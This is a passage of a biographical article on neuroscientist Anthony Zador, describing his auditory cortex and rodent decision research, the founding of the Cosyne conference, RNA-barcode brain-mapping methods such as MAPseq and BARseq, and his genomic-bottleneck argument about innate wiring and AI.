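# Anthony Zador: neuroscientist and advocate of brain-inspired AI

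## Training, laboratory work and the founding of the Cosyne meeting

Anthony Zador is an American neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biology research institute on Long Island, New York. His group studies how the brains of rats and mice turn sounds into decisions, and it developed MAPseq, a method for tracing the brain's wiring by sequencing RNA. He co-founded Cosyne, a large annual conference on computational neuroscience, and since 2019 he has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) developers should learn more from animal brains. His views on AI drew attention partly because he had trained in the theory of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, before he ran any experiments. Another reason was that he and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote a 2019 essay arguing that AI has no built-in drive to dominate people.

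A few basic terms recur throughout his work. A neuron is a cell that carries signals in the nervous system. It sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a fibre called the axon, whose branches meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition), and some synapses are much stronger than others. An artificial neural network is a program loosely modelled on this scheme, made of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from other units by a connection strength, or weight, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to increase an objective function, the quantity the network is meant to maximise, such as how often it labels a photograph correctly.

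### From network theory to the laboratory bench

Zador earned his first degree at the University of California, Berkeley, and an M.D. and a Ph.D. at Yale, finishing in 1994. Tom Brown and Christof Koch supervised his doctoral research. Koch was at the California Institute of Technology, where the work focused on machine learning and computational neuroscience, the mathematical modelling of how brains process information, according to Foresight Institute's *Anthony Zador*.

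His early papers draw on both subjects. The oldest journal article in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Browse by CSHL Author*, a catalogue of his publications, was written with Koch and Brown and published in 1990. It models the biophysics of a Hebbian synapse, which strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In 1996 he and Barak Pearlmutter published a study of the "VC dimension" of a simple model neuron. This term from machine learning theory means the size of the largest set of inputs that a system can divide into two groups in every possible way by changing its settings. It measures how flexible a learner is.

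Zador told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that "AI was the boogeyman" in his student days. The term then meant symbolic AI, which tried to produce intelligence with explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and people who worked on neural networks described themselves as doing the opposite of AI. Computational neuroscience and artificial neural networks, however, were "two sides of the same coin". A researcher would model how a circuit of neurons computes, extract the principle, and use it to build a better machine.

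As Zador remembers it, the pairing added a harder test for theories of the brain. Neuroscientists had long built quantitative models, but those models typically had to reproduce only a circuit's activity, not solve the problem that the circuit solves for the animal. His example is vision. From the 1960s to the 1980s, physiologists catalogued which features of a scene each visual neuron responds to, and he believes that many of them took the catalogue for an explanation of seeing. For a long time, the artificial systems that engineers built from such feature detectors worked badly. Zador admits that he inferred part of this history, which was before his time, and was still checking it with people who had been there. He still holds that an account of a brain circuit should yield something that works, and this standard underlies much of what he later said about AI.

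As a student he expected to pursue both halves of the field, but by the time he looked for a postdoctoral post he had decided he must choose. Interest in neural networks was waning a little, and he thought there was more to learn from the right experiments on real neurons, so he "retooled", he told Middlebrooks, as an experimentalist with a theorist's questions. He went to the Salk Institute in California to work with Charles Stevens, who, according to the Salk Institute (2022), pioneered many techniques for studying how messages cross synapses. There Zador worked on slices of brain tissue and took up information theory, which can be used to calculate how much a neuron's spikes can reveal about the signals that caused them. A 1998 paper applied it to synapses, which are unreliable and often fail to pass on a spike. He now finds the numbers from such calculations "boring and sterile", though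 he still values the way of thinking.

In 1999 he joined the faculty at Cold Spring Harbor, where he has remained. He is the Alle Davis and Maxine Harrison Professor of Neurosciences, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Anthony Zador*. The Transmitter's *Anthony Zador* and several other biographies give his title as "Alle Davis Harris Professor of Biology", but the laboratory's version is preferable because the laboratory awards the title. An older Simons Foundation biography also lists him as chair of neuroscience, a post he no longer holds. The laboratory lists him only as a professor, and the Foresight Institute lists him as a former chair.

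### What inhibition does in the auditory cortex

At Cold Spring Harbor, Zador's group concentrated on the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes sound. Each neuron there responds to only some frequencies. In a classic explanation, called lateral inhibition, a neuron's preferred frequencies excite it and neighbouring ones inhibit it, which narrows the range of frequencies it responds to. Wehr and Zador (2003) tested this in *Balanced inhibition underlies tuning and sharpens spike timing in auditory cortex* by measuring both kinds of input inside single neurons.

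Wehr and Zador recorded from 62 neurons in anaesthetised young rats while a loudspeaker played pure tones lasting 25 or 70 milliseconds. They sealed a fine glass pipette to each cell's membrane, which gave them electrical access to its interior. At any one voltage, such a recording shows only the sum of the excitatory and inhibitory currents, but the two can be separated because each falls to zero at a different voltage. They therefore repeated the same tone while holding the cell at different voltages, and plotted current against voltage for each instant. The slope of the line gave the total strength of the input, and the voltage at which it crossed zero gave the mix of excitation and inhibition.

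Excitation and inhibition covered almost the same range of sounds. In the 31 cells where a drug suppressed spikes to give a cleaner measurement, their strengths rose and fell together across frequencies and loudness levels, with a correlation of 0.80. Some tones at the edge of a cell's range evoked excitation alone. No tone evoked inhibition alone, although lateral inhibition predicts that response at the edges.

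Earlier work had found that drugs that block inhibition make neurons respond to a wider range of frequencies, which seemed to conflict with the idea that inhibition and excitation have the same frequency tuning. Wehr and Zador explained this by comparing a neuron's excitation to an iceberg, with the threshold for firing as the waterline. Inhibition with the same tuning lowers the iceberg, so the neuron responds to fewer frequencies. Blocking that inhibition raises the iceberg without changing its shape, so the neuron responds to more of them.

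If inhibition does not set a cell's preferences, it may control when the cell fires. Inhibition typically arrived 1 to 4 milliseconds after excitation, with a mean delay of 2.4 milliseconds, and ended the response after one spike or at most a few. In a small computer simulation, when input arrival times varied by 1 millisecond from trial to trial and inhibition followed excitation by about 2.5 milliseconds, the output spike's timing varied by only 0.6 milliseconds. When excitation and inhibition balanced only on average over a tenth of a second, the variation grew to 4.7 milliseconds.

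That second arrangement resembled Michael Shadlen and William Newsome's 1998 account of the cortex, in which balanced inputs make neurons fire irregularly. Wehr and Zador found evidence for the opposite, at least for brief tones in the auditory cortex of an anesthetized animal. They were cautious about how far the result applied. One tone can suppress the response to a later one for hundreds of milliseconds, much longer than the inhibition they had recorded, and they returned to that problem in a 2005 paper. The 2003 article contains no claim about machines. It bears indirectly on Zador's later interests because a fine detail of the circuit, a lag of two or three milliseconds, appears to serve a useful function that a description of the neuron's preferences would miss.

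### Training rodents to make decisions

Zador told Middlebrooks that he did not appreciate how much the study of sensory signals had left out until he started his own laboratory. It had overlooked the fact that animals use these signals to guide their behaviour. Some researchers did study decisions, but mostly in monkeys. Abbott (2010) wrote in *The rat pack* that neuroscientists had thought primates offered the only route to understanding human cognition.

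Zador and Zachary Mainen helped to change that at Cold Spring Harbor by adapting to rodents the quantitative methods used to measure perception in people and monkeys. The two had been co-authors since 1990, when both published with Brown. The standard apparatus is a box with three holes in a wall. The animal pokes its nose into the middle hole, which starts a sound or releases a smell, and then goes to the left or right hole to answer. A correct choice earns a drop of water. Mainen's best-known early experiments of this kind used smells, while Zador's laboratory turned to sounds. Carandini and Churchland (2013), in *Probing perceptual decisions in rodents*, trace the three-hole box to Cold Spring Harbor and note that many laboratories adopted it.

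In simpler tests, a loss of motivation can look like a loss of hearing. If a rat must lick a spout when it hears a tone and otherwise do nothing, it may stop licking because it failed to hear the tone or because it has drunk enough. The design avoids this ambiguity by making the animal choose between two answers on every trial. The experimenter can also vary the difficulty and plot how often the animal chooses each side, which gives a smooth curve against which to measure the effect of any interference with the brain. A habit of favouring one side shifts the curve, while confusion about the sounds flattens it.

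Zador's group spent several years developing "tricks to train rats", as he told Sharlach in *May the Best Rodent Win*, before they were confident that the animals could pay attention and make decisions about what they sensed. Many researchers still thought mice were not intelligent enough for such work, which was a problem because most of the new genetic tools were for mice. In 2014 Santiago Jaramillo and Zador reported that mice and rats performed at similar levels on a task that required them to adapt their decisions. Zador and Mainen later joined the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that published a standardised decision task for mice in 2021 so that laboratories could reproduce one another's measurements.

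In Zador's own laboratory, this groundwork led most directly to a study of how hearing guides action. In *Corticostriatal neurons in auditory cortex drive decisions during auditory discrimination*, Znamenskiy and Zador (2013) asked which neurons carry the information that decides a rat's choice. The rats heard a "cloud of tones", a stream of short overlapping notes with a new one every 10 milliseconds. They could get water on one side if most of the notes were low (5 to 10 kilohertz) and on the other if most were high (20 to 40 kilohertz). On the easiest clouds, they chose correctly almost 100 per cent of the time.

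Neurons that prefer similar frequencies lie close together in the auditory cortex, so activating a cluster that prefers high frequencies should make the rat behave as if it had heard more high notes. The experimenters activated the neurons with optogenetics, which gives neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein. Depending on the protein, light from an implanted fibre then makes the neurons fire or silences them.

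Znamenskiy and Zador's first attempt, in which they put the protein into cortical neurons of every kind, failed. Light swayed the rats' choices, but in a direction unrelated to the preferred frequency of the spot, and the animals became worse at the task. So they targeted only neurons whose axons run to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. They injected one virus into the striatum, where it entered the axons and travelled back to the cell bodies in the cortex. A second virus, injected into the cortex, produced the light-sensitive protein only in cells that the first virus had reached.

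This time, stimulation at 33 sites in two rats pushed choices towards the side that matched each site's preferred frequency, as the map predicted. The effect at any single site was slight, and only one of the 33 sessions was statistically significant by itself, since each had only about 70 trials with light. The main evidence is the trend across sites, which was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006). Silencing the same type of neuron at 24 sites in three rats pushed choices in the opposite direction. This result matters more than the stimulation result because it indicates that rats normally rely on these cells for the task, and do not merely react when the cells are driven artificially.

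The light might still have acted indirectly, with the stimulated cells exciting their neighbours and the neighbours influencing the choice by some other path. But the bias persisted when the experimenters silenced the auditory cortex with a drug and used light to stimulate the axons in the striatum directly.

The silencing had clear effects at sites with only about 1,000 to 2,400 light-sensitive neurons within a millimetre of the fibre, or 0.35 to 0.83 per cent of the neurons in that volume. In a press release carried by AudiologyOnline, the laboratory compared these neurons to the Electoral College, a small body that passes on the votes of a much larger population. Znamenskiy and Zador left open whether other pathways contribute in parallel. Even so, the contrast between the failed attempt and the successful one is hard to explain unless a neuron's role depends heavily on where its axon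 goes, which a recording of its activity does not reveal.

Learning appears to act on the same pathway. In 2015 Qiaojie Xiong, Znamenskiy and Zador reported selective changes in the connections from cortex to striatum as animals learned to tell sounds apart. In 2021 Sanchari Ghosh and Zador reported that such changes persist after the animals have had to reverse what they learned. A change in synaptic strength is the biological counterpart of a change in a network's weights, so these experiments returned Zador to the subject of his doctorate.

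### Cosyne

Zador's move from theory to experiment had left him between two professions that had little contact with each other. He described the consequences in *The origins of COSYNE*, a 2024 essay in The Transmitter for the conference's twentieth anniversary. His first scientific meeting, in 1988, was an invitation-only gathering on neural networks at Snowbird, a Utah ski resort, where some of the best discussions took place on the chair lifts. The participants came mostly from physics, computer science and engineering, and they included LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield, Terrence Sejnowski and Sara Solla.

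The Snowbird meeting grew into an open conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS), which covered both biological and artificial networks. It was one of the few places where computational neuroscientists felt welcome; elsewhere, experimentalists kept asking them what use theory was. Zador attended regularly as a graduate student. By the mid-1990s, however, the conference had shifted to pure machine learning, and neuroscience had become an afterthought. NeurIPS has since become one of the AI industry's main conferences.

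Zador, by then a postdoctoral researcher in Stevens's laboratory, started a replacement, the Neural Information and Coding (NIC) workshop, which first met in 1996 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He modelled it on Snowbird, keeping it small, invitation-only and close to good skiing. Later workshops were held at resorts in Montana, Utah, Switzerland and France.

Every scientific community uses terms that its members never need to define but outsiders do not understand. For experimentalists without mathematical training, the main obstacle was equations. Zador guessed that theorists would sit through a talk full of laboratory jargon more readily than experimentalists would sit through one full of mathematics, so an evenly divided programme would have lost half of the audience. He therefore gave experimentalists the larger share of the talks, and he credits that bias, along with the skiing, for the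 success of the first workshop.

By the early 2000s there was demand for a version that anyone could attend. Computational and Systems Neuroscience, or Cosyne, first met at Cold Spring Harbor from 24 to 28 March 2004, with 200 participants. COSYNE lists Zador, Alexandre Pouget, Carlos Brody and Michael Shadlen as its founders, and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's announcement at the time named the same four as organisers, though some accounts mention Zador alone or with only one or two partners. Four months before the meeting, Wehr and Zador had disputed Shadlen's account of irregular firing in print. Shadlen's co-author Newsome was an invited speaker, as were Hopfield and Sejnowski from the Snowbird days. The announcement invited experimentalists who used or hoped to use computational methods, and theorists whose problems mattered to experimentalists. Most talks were to be short and on unpublished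 work.

In 2005 the organisers borrowed a two-part format from NeurIPS, with a main meeting in a city followed by workshops at a ski resort. A handful of people ran everything. Zador signed a contract with a hotel in Salt Lake City and realised only afterwards that he might have personally owed up to $100,000 if too few people had come. Programme committees and a part-time coordinator eventually took over most of the work. Since 2008 a man and a woman have chaired each meeting, one of them a theorist and the other an experimentalist. Zador once arranged this balance himself, but it is now a rule.

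The main meeting has kept a single track, with one talk at a time, so that everyone can hear it. According to The Transmitter essay, the organisers have limited attendance despite growing demand because a larger conference would split into parallel sessions, and theorists and experimentalists could go back to avoiding each other. Cosyne still outgrew the ski resorts, which also became too expensive, and the last workshops on the slopes took place in 2023. The 2026 meeting was in Lisbon, with workshops in nearby Cascais. COSYNE reports that more than 1,000 researchers attend each year.

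Zador thinks that the gap between theorists and experimentalists has narrowed considerably, "perhaps due in some small part" to Cosyne. He is right to be modest, since cheap computing and much larger data sets would have pushed experimentalists towards mathematics anyway. He observes that a talk at Cosyne today is likely to contain slides full of equations, and that the speaker may well be an experimentalist. He has also noticed that artificial neural networks, which were important to computational neuroscience in the 1980s and then became less so, are again a major influence at the meeting.

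## Mapping brain wiring with RNA barcodes

Znamenskiy and Zador's auditory experiments had suggested that a neuron's role depends on where its axon goes, but neuroscientists had no quick way to trace the axons of many individual neurons. To trace one axon, a researcher filled its neuron with a dye or fluorescent protein and followed the axon through the brain under a microscope, which typically took at least a week of hands-on work.

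Bulk labelling is faster. The researcher injects a tracer that fills many neurons around one spot, then looks for the regions where their axons end. But the image doesn't show which axon belongs to which neuron. If the axons from one area reach three others, the image would look the same whether each neuron projects to just one of the three or every neuron branches to all of them. The difference matters because the first arrangement could send each region a separate message, while the second would send all three the same one. Labelling neurons in different colours helps only a little, since a microscope can reliably separate five to ten colours at most.

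### The 2012 proposal

In *Sequencing the Connectome* (2012), Zador, Dubnau and colleagues proposed mapping the brain's connections by sequencing DNA instead of using microscopes. A connectome is a complete map of which neurons in a brain connect to which. At the time, biologists had one for a single species, the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Making it had taken more than 50 person-years of work with electron microscopes, which were needed because ordinary light microscopes cannot show whether two fibres form a synapse or merely pass close together. Meanwhile, the cost of reading DNA had fallen a thousandfold between January 2008 and July 2011, and Zador and colleagues wanted neuroscience to benefit from that fall.

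Their scheme would first give each neuron a barcode, a random sequence of nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA. Twenty letters allow about a trillion barcodes, far more than the number of neurons in a mouse brain, which is under 100 million. Next, a virus that naturally crosses synapses, such as rabies, would carry copies of each neuron's barcode into the neurons connected to it. Every neuron would then contain its own "host" barcode and several "invader" barcodes. Finally, an enzyme would join host and invader barcodes into pairs inside each cell. Researchers could then extract the DNA from the whole brain at once and sequence the pairs. A strand that combined barcodes B and D would show that neurons B and D were connected.

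Zador and colleagues estimated the sequencing cost of mapping a mouse's cortex. They assumed 4 million neurons with 1,000 connections each, which makes 4 billion pairs of 20-letter barcodes, or 160 billion letters. Reading three times that many letters would catch about 95 per cent of the connections and cost $48,000 at 2011 prices. They also estimated $1 for a fruit fly, but the same arithmetic with their assumption of 10 million connections gives about $120. Both estimates cover only sequencing.

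The method's list of barcode pairs would not record the shape of each neuron or the size and position of its synapses, all of which electron microscope images show. Zador and colleagues expected most of the method's errors to be missed connections, whereas an error in tracing a fibre through a stack of images can assign a synapse to the wrong cell. They had begun work with pseudorabies, a herpesvirus, but acknowledged that they still had to overcome its toxicity to neurons and stop it from spreading beyond a neuron's direct partners.

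### How MAPseq works

Kebschull, Garcia da Silva and colleagues (2016) introduced the programme's first barcoding method, MAPseq (Multiplexed Analysis of Projections by Sequencing), in *High-Throughput Mapping of Single-Neuron Projections by Sequencing of Barcoded RNA*. MAPseq identifies the regions each neuron's axon reaches, which is a simpler task than mapping synapses. Justus Kebschull, then a doctoral student in Zador's laboratory, conceived the study with Ian Peikon and Zador, and carried out the experiments with Pedro Garcia da Silva. Funding came from the US National Institutes of Health, the Simons Foundation, the Brain Research Foundation, a Paul Allen award and IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

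The experimenters begin with a library of viruses, each carrying a random 30-letter RNA barcode. They use a form of Sindbis virus that makes infected cells produce large amounts of RNA but cannot spread from one cell to another. They inject a small dose into the region they want to study, so that most infected neurons take up only one virus particle and therefore one barcode.

Each infected neuron then fills with copies of its barcode. The virus also carries the gene for a protein that binds to the barcode RNA and transports it down the axon to the terminals. Zador's laboratory had designed this protein for its larger project to map synapses.

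After 44 hours, the experimenters freeze the brain, cut it into slices 0.3 millimetres thick and dissect out the injection site and the possible target regions. They extract the RNA from each piece and copy it into DNA, adding a tag that identifies the piece and a random tag for each RNA molecule. Sequencing requires many copies of the DNA, and some sequences copy more readily than others, so the experimenters count the different random tags to work out how many RNA molecules there were originally.

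Researchers then sequence the barcodes from all the regions together and match those in the target regions to those at the injection site. This produces a table with a row for each barcode and a column for each region, where the counts indicate how much axon a neuron has in each region. The procedure takes less than a week, however many neurons carry barcodes.

### Barcode collisions and other errors

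If two neurons share a barcode, they appear in the table as one neuron with the targets of both. Thirty letters allow about a billion billion sequences, but only a tiny fraction survive the process of making the virus, so the risk depends on how many barcodes the library really contains. Suppose it has N equally common barcodes and k neurons take one each at random. A given neuron's barcode differs from any one other neuron's with probability 1 − 1/N, and from all the others' with probability

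F = (1 − 1/N)^(k − 1).

For 1,000 neurons and a million barcodes, F is 0.999. Each neuron has about a 0.1 per cent chance of sharing its barcode with another, so on average one neuron in the sample is affected. The chance that at least one pair matches is much higher, about 39 per cent, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. One bad row in a thousand does little harm, but the proportion rises with the number of neurons. If 100,000 neurons were labelled from the same library, nearly 10 per cent would share a barcode with another neuron.

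Kebschull and colleagues used a library of about a million barcodes. Some were more common than others, which made it more likely that two neurons would share one. The team calculated that more than 99 per cent of the neurons in their experiment would still have a unique barcode. They also checked this directly by comparing four animals injected with the same library, since any barcode found in two animals must have labelled two different neurons. This happened with only 3 of 992 barcodes.

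The opposite error, several barcodes in one neuron, was more common, affecting about 21 per cent of the infected cells that they isolated and sequenced individually. It matters less because the neuron appears in the table more than once but with the right targets each time. Overall, they estimated MAPseq's false positive rate at 1.4 per cent and its false negative rate at 8.6 per cent, with a standard error of 6 percentage points on the second figure.

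### The locus coeruleus experiment

Kebschull and colleagues first used MAPseq to study a disputed question about the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 2,000 neurons in the mouse brainstem. It is the cortex's only source of noradrenaline, a chemical that regulates alertness and attention. Bulk tracing had suggested that locus coeruleus neurons project almost everywhere and so broadcast one general signal, but other experiments had found separate groups that projected to different parts of the cortex.

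The team injected the virus on the right side of four mice and recovered 995 barcodes, representing roughly as many neurons. They looked for these barcodes in the olfactory bulb, which processes smell, and in 22 slices that divided the cortex on the same side from front to back. Most neurons projected much more strongly to some places than to others. One barcode appeared 223 times in the fifth slice and not at all in the twentieth. But the neurons that reached the cortex also sent weak branches across 65 per cent of it on average. Kebschull and colleagues compared this arrangement to a plant with one main stalk and many small shoots.

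This pattern could explain why earlier studies disagreed. When the team added all the neurons together, the projections covered the cortex evenly, as they do in bulk tracing. The team also simulated one of the earlier bulk methods on the MAPseq data and reproduced that method's finding of indiscriminate projections, because it weights weak and strong branches equally. As another check, the team counted pairs of nearly identical rows, which neurons with two barcodes should produce. The count implied that 18.6 per cent of neurons were doubly labelled, close to the 21 per cent found in isolated cells.

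Because the slices ran from front to back, the experiment could not detect differences between the middle and the side of the cortex. It could also pick up barcodes from axons that only passed through a region, although the team avoided the large fibre bundles when dissecting. It did not show whether the brain uses these separate routes to control its regions separately. *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* (2026) reconstructed complete neurons from images and also found that they had different primary targets. But once an axon reached its target, it spread through a large volume with no clear sign of further specificity. These results support MAPseq's broad conclusion more strongly than they support the sharp peaks it found within the cortex.

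Other laboratories adopted the method, and some had Cold Spring Harbor do the sequencing. For *Networks of habenula-projecting cortical neurons regulate cocaine seeking* (2021), researchers injected the virus into the front of the cortex, and the institute's MAPseq core facility sequenced the samples. Kebschull, who now runs a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, has continued to improve the technique. In *MAPseq2* (2026), Kim, Qi and colleagues from his group report that their protocol is up to ten times more sensitive than the previous best and costs as little as a tenth as much.

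### BARseq and the position of each cell

Researchers must break up the tissue to extract RNA for MAPseq, so they lose the exact position of each cell body. This also makes it hard to relate a neuron's projections to its other properties, such as which genes are active. Xiaoyin Chen led the work in Zador's laboratory to address these problems. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2019) described the resulting method, BARseq (Barcoded Anatomy Resolved by Sequencing), in *High-Throughput Mapping of Long-Range Neuronal Projection Using In Situ Sequencing*.

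In BARseq, the researchers leave slices of the injection site intact and read the barcodes under a microscope. They copy each barcode into DNA, then make many more copies, which form a ball less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. They add nucleotides that glow in four colours, one for each letter, and photograph the slice. The colour of a cell gives the first letter of its barcode, and each further round of chemistry and photography gives the next. In a test of 25 rounds, the barcodes read from 50 of 51 randomly chosen cells exactly matched one in the library, and the other differed by one letter. By comparison, random sequences differed from their nearest match by seven letters on average.

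Chen and colleagues used BARseq to map 3,579 neurons in the mouse auditory cortex, which Zador's group had long studied, to 11 target areas. The best microscope studies at the time had traced about 50 neurons in a single cortical area. The BARseq map reproduced the known layering of three major classes of projection neuron. The team also used active genes to define subtypes of neurons, and found one projection pattern almost exclusively in certain subtypes of one class. They could not have found that link from gene activity or anatomy alone.

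To check the method, Chen and colleagues injected a conventional tracer, which travels back along axons, into the auditory cortex on the opposite side of the brain. BARseq identified 12 of the 13 barcoded neurons that the tracer had labelled. It also found 31 that the tracer had missed, and they argued that these were real because their barcode counts were well above background. The result is encouraging, but there were too few cells for a precise comparison.

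The same chemistry can read the RNA of a cell's own genes. *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity* (2024) measured the activity of 104 genes in 10.3 million cells from nine mouse forebrain hemispheres, including 4,194,658 cortical neurons. The study did not trace these neurons' axons, but it found that areas with a similar mix of cell types tended to be closely connected. Removing both eyes from newborn mice changed the mix in the visual areas.

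BARseq gives the exact position of the cell body but not of the axon's endings. Researchers still cut out the target areas and sequence them in bulk, so the map of the targets is only as fine as the dissection. Zador's group described a later version in *Massive Multiplexing of Spatially Resolved Single Neuron Projections with Axonal BARseq* (2023) that removes this limit by reading barcodes in the axons as well.

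Chen, now at the Allen Institute in Seattle, has since used BARseq in primates with Kebschull and others. In *Conserved and specialized features of thalamocortical wiring revealed by single-cell projection mapping*, Fan, Scott and colleagues (2026) used the method to compare 708 neurons from the marmoset thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, with 1,518 from the mouse thalamus. Their mouse results correlated with a standard bulk-tracing atlas (0.62) about as well as repeated injections within the atlas correlated with each other (0.64).

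### How close the field is to a map of synapses

None of these methods shows which cells an axon connects to. MAPseq can show that a neuron in the thalamus projects to the cortex, but not whether it synapses there on excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons or both. Zador's laboratory returned to that problem with SYNseq, which Peikon, Kebschull and colleagues (2017) presented in *Using high-throughput barcode sequencing to efficiently map connectomes*. Progress across the field was slow, and barcode maps of connections on a substantial scale did not appear until 2026, when two other groups reported them.

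One group works at the Francis Crick Institute in London under Petr Znamenskiy, who earlier studied auditory decisions with Zador. In *Barcoded Rabies In Situ Connectomics for high-throughput reconstruction of neural circuits*, Becalick, Blot and colleagues (2026) credit the 2012 proposal. Like that proposal, their method (BRISC) relies on a virus that crosses synapses, in this case rabies. They remove a gene that the virus needs in order to spread and supply it separately to a few "starter" neurons. The virus carries its barcode backwards from these starters to the neurons that send them signals, and it stops there because those neurons lack the gene. The researchers then read the barcodes in intact slices, much as in BARseq, and match each starter to its inputs.

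Collisions, in which neurons share a barcode by chance, had been the main obstacle. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), a team led by Chen, had tried a similar approach in *Rabies virus-based barcoded neuroanatomy resolved by single-cell RNA and in situ sequencing*. Becalick and colleagues calculated that the earlier team's barcode library could label only 28 starter neurons before more than 5 per cent of them shared a barcode, compared with 1,320 for their own library.

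In one mouse, Becalick and colleagues mapped inputs to 385 neurons in the visual cortex and identified 7,814 probable connections. The patterns between cortical layers agreed with what was already known, which suggests that most of the connections are real. But the map is far from complete, because they estimate that the virus reaches about 10 per cent of each starter's partners, and fewer than half of those lay in the tissue they sequenced. They must also keep starters to no more than about 3 in every 1,000 cells, or the starters will pass barcodes to one another. The method can therefore currently sample a circuit's connections but cannot record all of them in one brain.

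The second method, Connectome-seq, is closer to the idea of sequencing barcodes in pairs. Boxuan Zhao's group at the University of Illinois uses proteins to carry each neuron's barcodes to its synapses, then isolates the synapses and sequences the two barcodes at each one. The group mapped more than 1,000 neurons in a circuit that links the brainstem to the cerebellum, according to the university's announcement by Touchstone (2026), *RNA barcodes enable high-speed mapping of connections in the brain*. Some of the connections were between cell types that nobody had known to be directly connected in the adult brain. Zhao described mapping the whole mouse brain as a future goal. The study appeared in *Nature Methods*, where Zador and his colleague Gilbert Henry published an article on the subject, *Synaptic connectomics by sequencing*, in April 2026.

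The 2012 goal is therefore only partly met. Researchers can now use sequencing to identify connections between individual neurons, but only in samples of hundreds or thousands of cells, and the cortex of one mouse has millions. Using microscopy, researchers completed the connectome of a fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. Balwit's *Barcoding Brains* puts the cost at more than $40 million, about 95 per cent of which paid for people to correct the computer's tracing errors. E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit research organisation, combines the two approaches by labelling neurons with protein barcodes that software can use to follow them through images of chemically expanded tissue. This keeps the information about shape and synapses that sequencing loses.

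Zador has also explored whether barcodes could transfer wiring from one network to another. In *Network cloning using DNA barcodes*, Shuvaev, Başerdem, Zador and colleagues (2019) proved mathematically that such copying is possible in principle. They reasoned that the connections in a biological or artificial network summarize the experience that trained it, and may be much more compact than the original data.

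## From innate wiring to the case for neuroscience in AI

Later in 2019, in *A critique of pure learning*, Zador made a similar argument about animals, except that their wiring mostly summarised their ancestors' experience. He argued that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules that evolution has encoded in the genome, and that AI researchers had put too much faith in learning.

### What animals can do without learning

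The most successful artificial networks of the time relied on supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. One system used more than 10 million questions and answers. A child would have to ask a question every second for nearly four months, without sleeping, to collect that many. Children don't learn this way, so LeCun, Hinton and others supposed that brains rely mainly on unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled sights and sounds. If so, engineers would need to discover an unsupervised method as good as the brain's.

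Zador doubted that any learning method would be enough, because most animals have far less time to learn than a child. Squirrels leap between trees at a few months old, colts walk the day they are born, and spiders are born ready to hunt. His best evidence comes from deer mice, because it separates inheritance from upbringing instead of showing only that a skill appears early. Closely related species dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

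He also explained why evolution would favour such skills. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, while a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If they are otherwise equal, more of the first species survive the month, and they reproduce sooner. Learning is an advantage when an animal's surroundings change within its lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

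Zador held that animals learn quickly because the circuits they start with are already well organised. Young rats form a map of space in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, the first time they explore outside the nest. They are born with the ability to make maps but must learn the content of each one. An artificial network that starts with random weights lacks this innate organisation, so its training must do the work of both evolution and learning. Zador suggested that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for this training as "supervised learning".

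Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from newborn animals. Middlebrooks told Zador about Justin Wood, who raises chicks in boxes that control everything they see. He said Wood's results had changed him from a believer in innate knowledge to a believer in learning. Zador replied that nature and nurture both matter. He added that Wood was wrong, then admitted he had "no idea" and promised to look at the work.

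### Why the genome cannot list every connection

The essay is best known for a piece of arithmetic. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four letters and so carries 2 bits, which gives at most 6 billion bits, or a little under a gigabyte. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 10^14 connections. Picking out one target among 10^11 neurons takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

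10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

That is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador put the gap at six orders of magnitude or more. His figures give a slightly smaller gap, but they leave out the strength of each connection.

A genome can store the full wiring of a small brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for the worm *C. elegans*. A table showing which of its 302 neurons connect to which needs about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. A mammal's genome is too small for such a table, so it must instead contain rules for growing connections. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire up a grid of any size.

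Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggested that it might be useful. A network with too many adjustable weights can overfit, learning accidental details of its training examples and then failing on new ones. A genome too small to store such details would keep only the wiring rules that work in many situations. Zador cited the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, as a hint that evolution could have produced a larger human genome. This is weak evidence, since much of a very large genome can be repetitive DNA with no bearing on the brain.

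The arithmetic also doesn't prove the essay's main claim. It shows that the genome can't list every connection, but not that the genome determines more of the wiring than experience or chance does. On its own, a small genome could just as well mean that learning has to supply most of the detail. The evidence for innate wiring comes from the colts and the deer mice. The arithmetic does raise the question of whether a very short set of rules can produce a network with a specific skill, which engineers can test.

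### Compressing one network with another

Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi, Alexei Koulakov and Zador tested this with two artificial networks. The larger "p-network" (for phenotype, an organism's traits) performs a task, and the smaller "g-network" represents the genome. Each neuron in the p-network has a label, a short string of binary digits that loosely represents the molecules on a real neuron's surface. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and predicts the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every possible connection produces the p-network.

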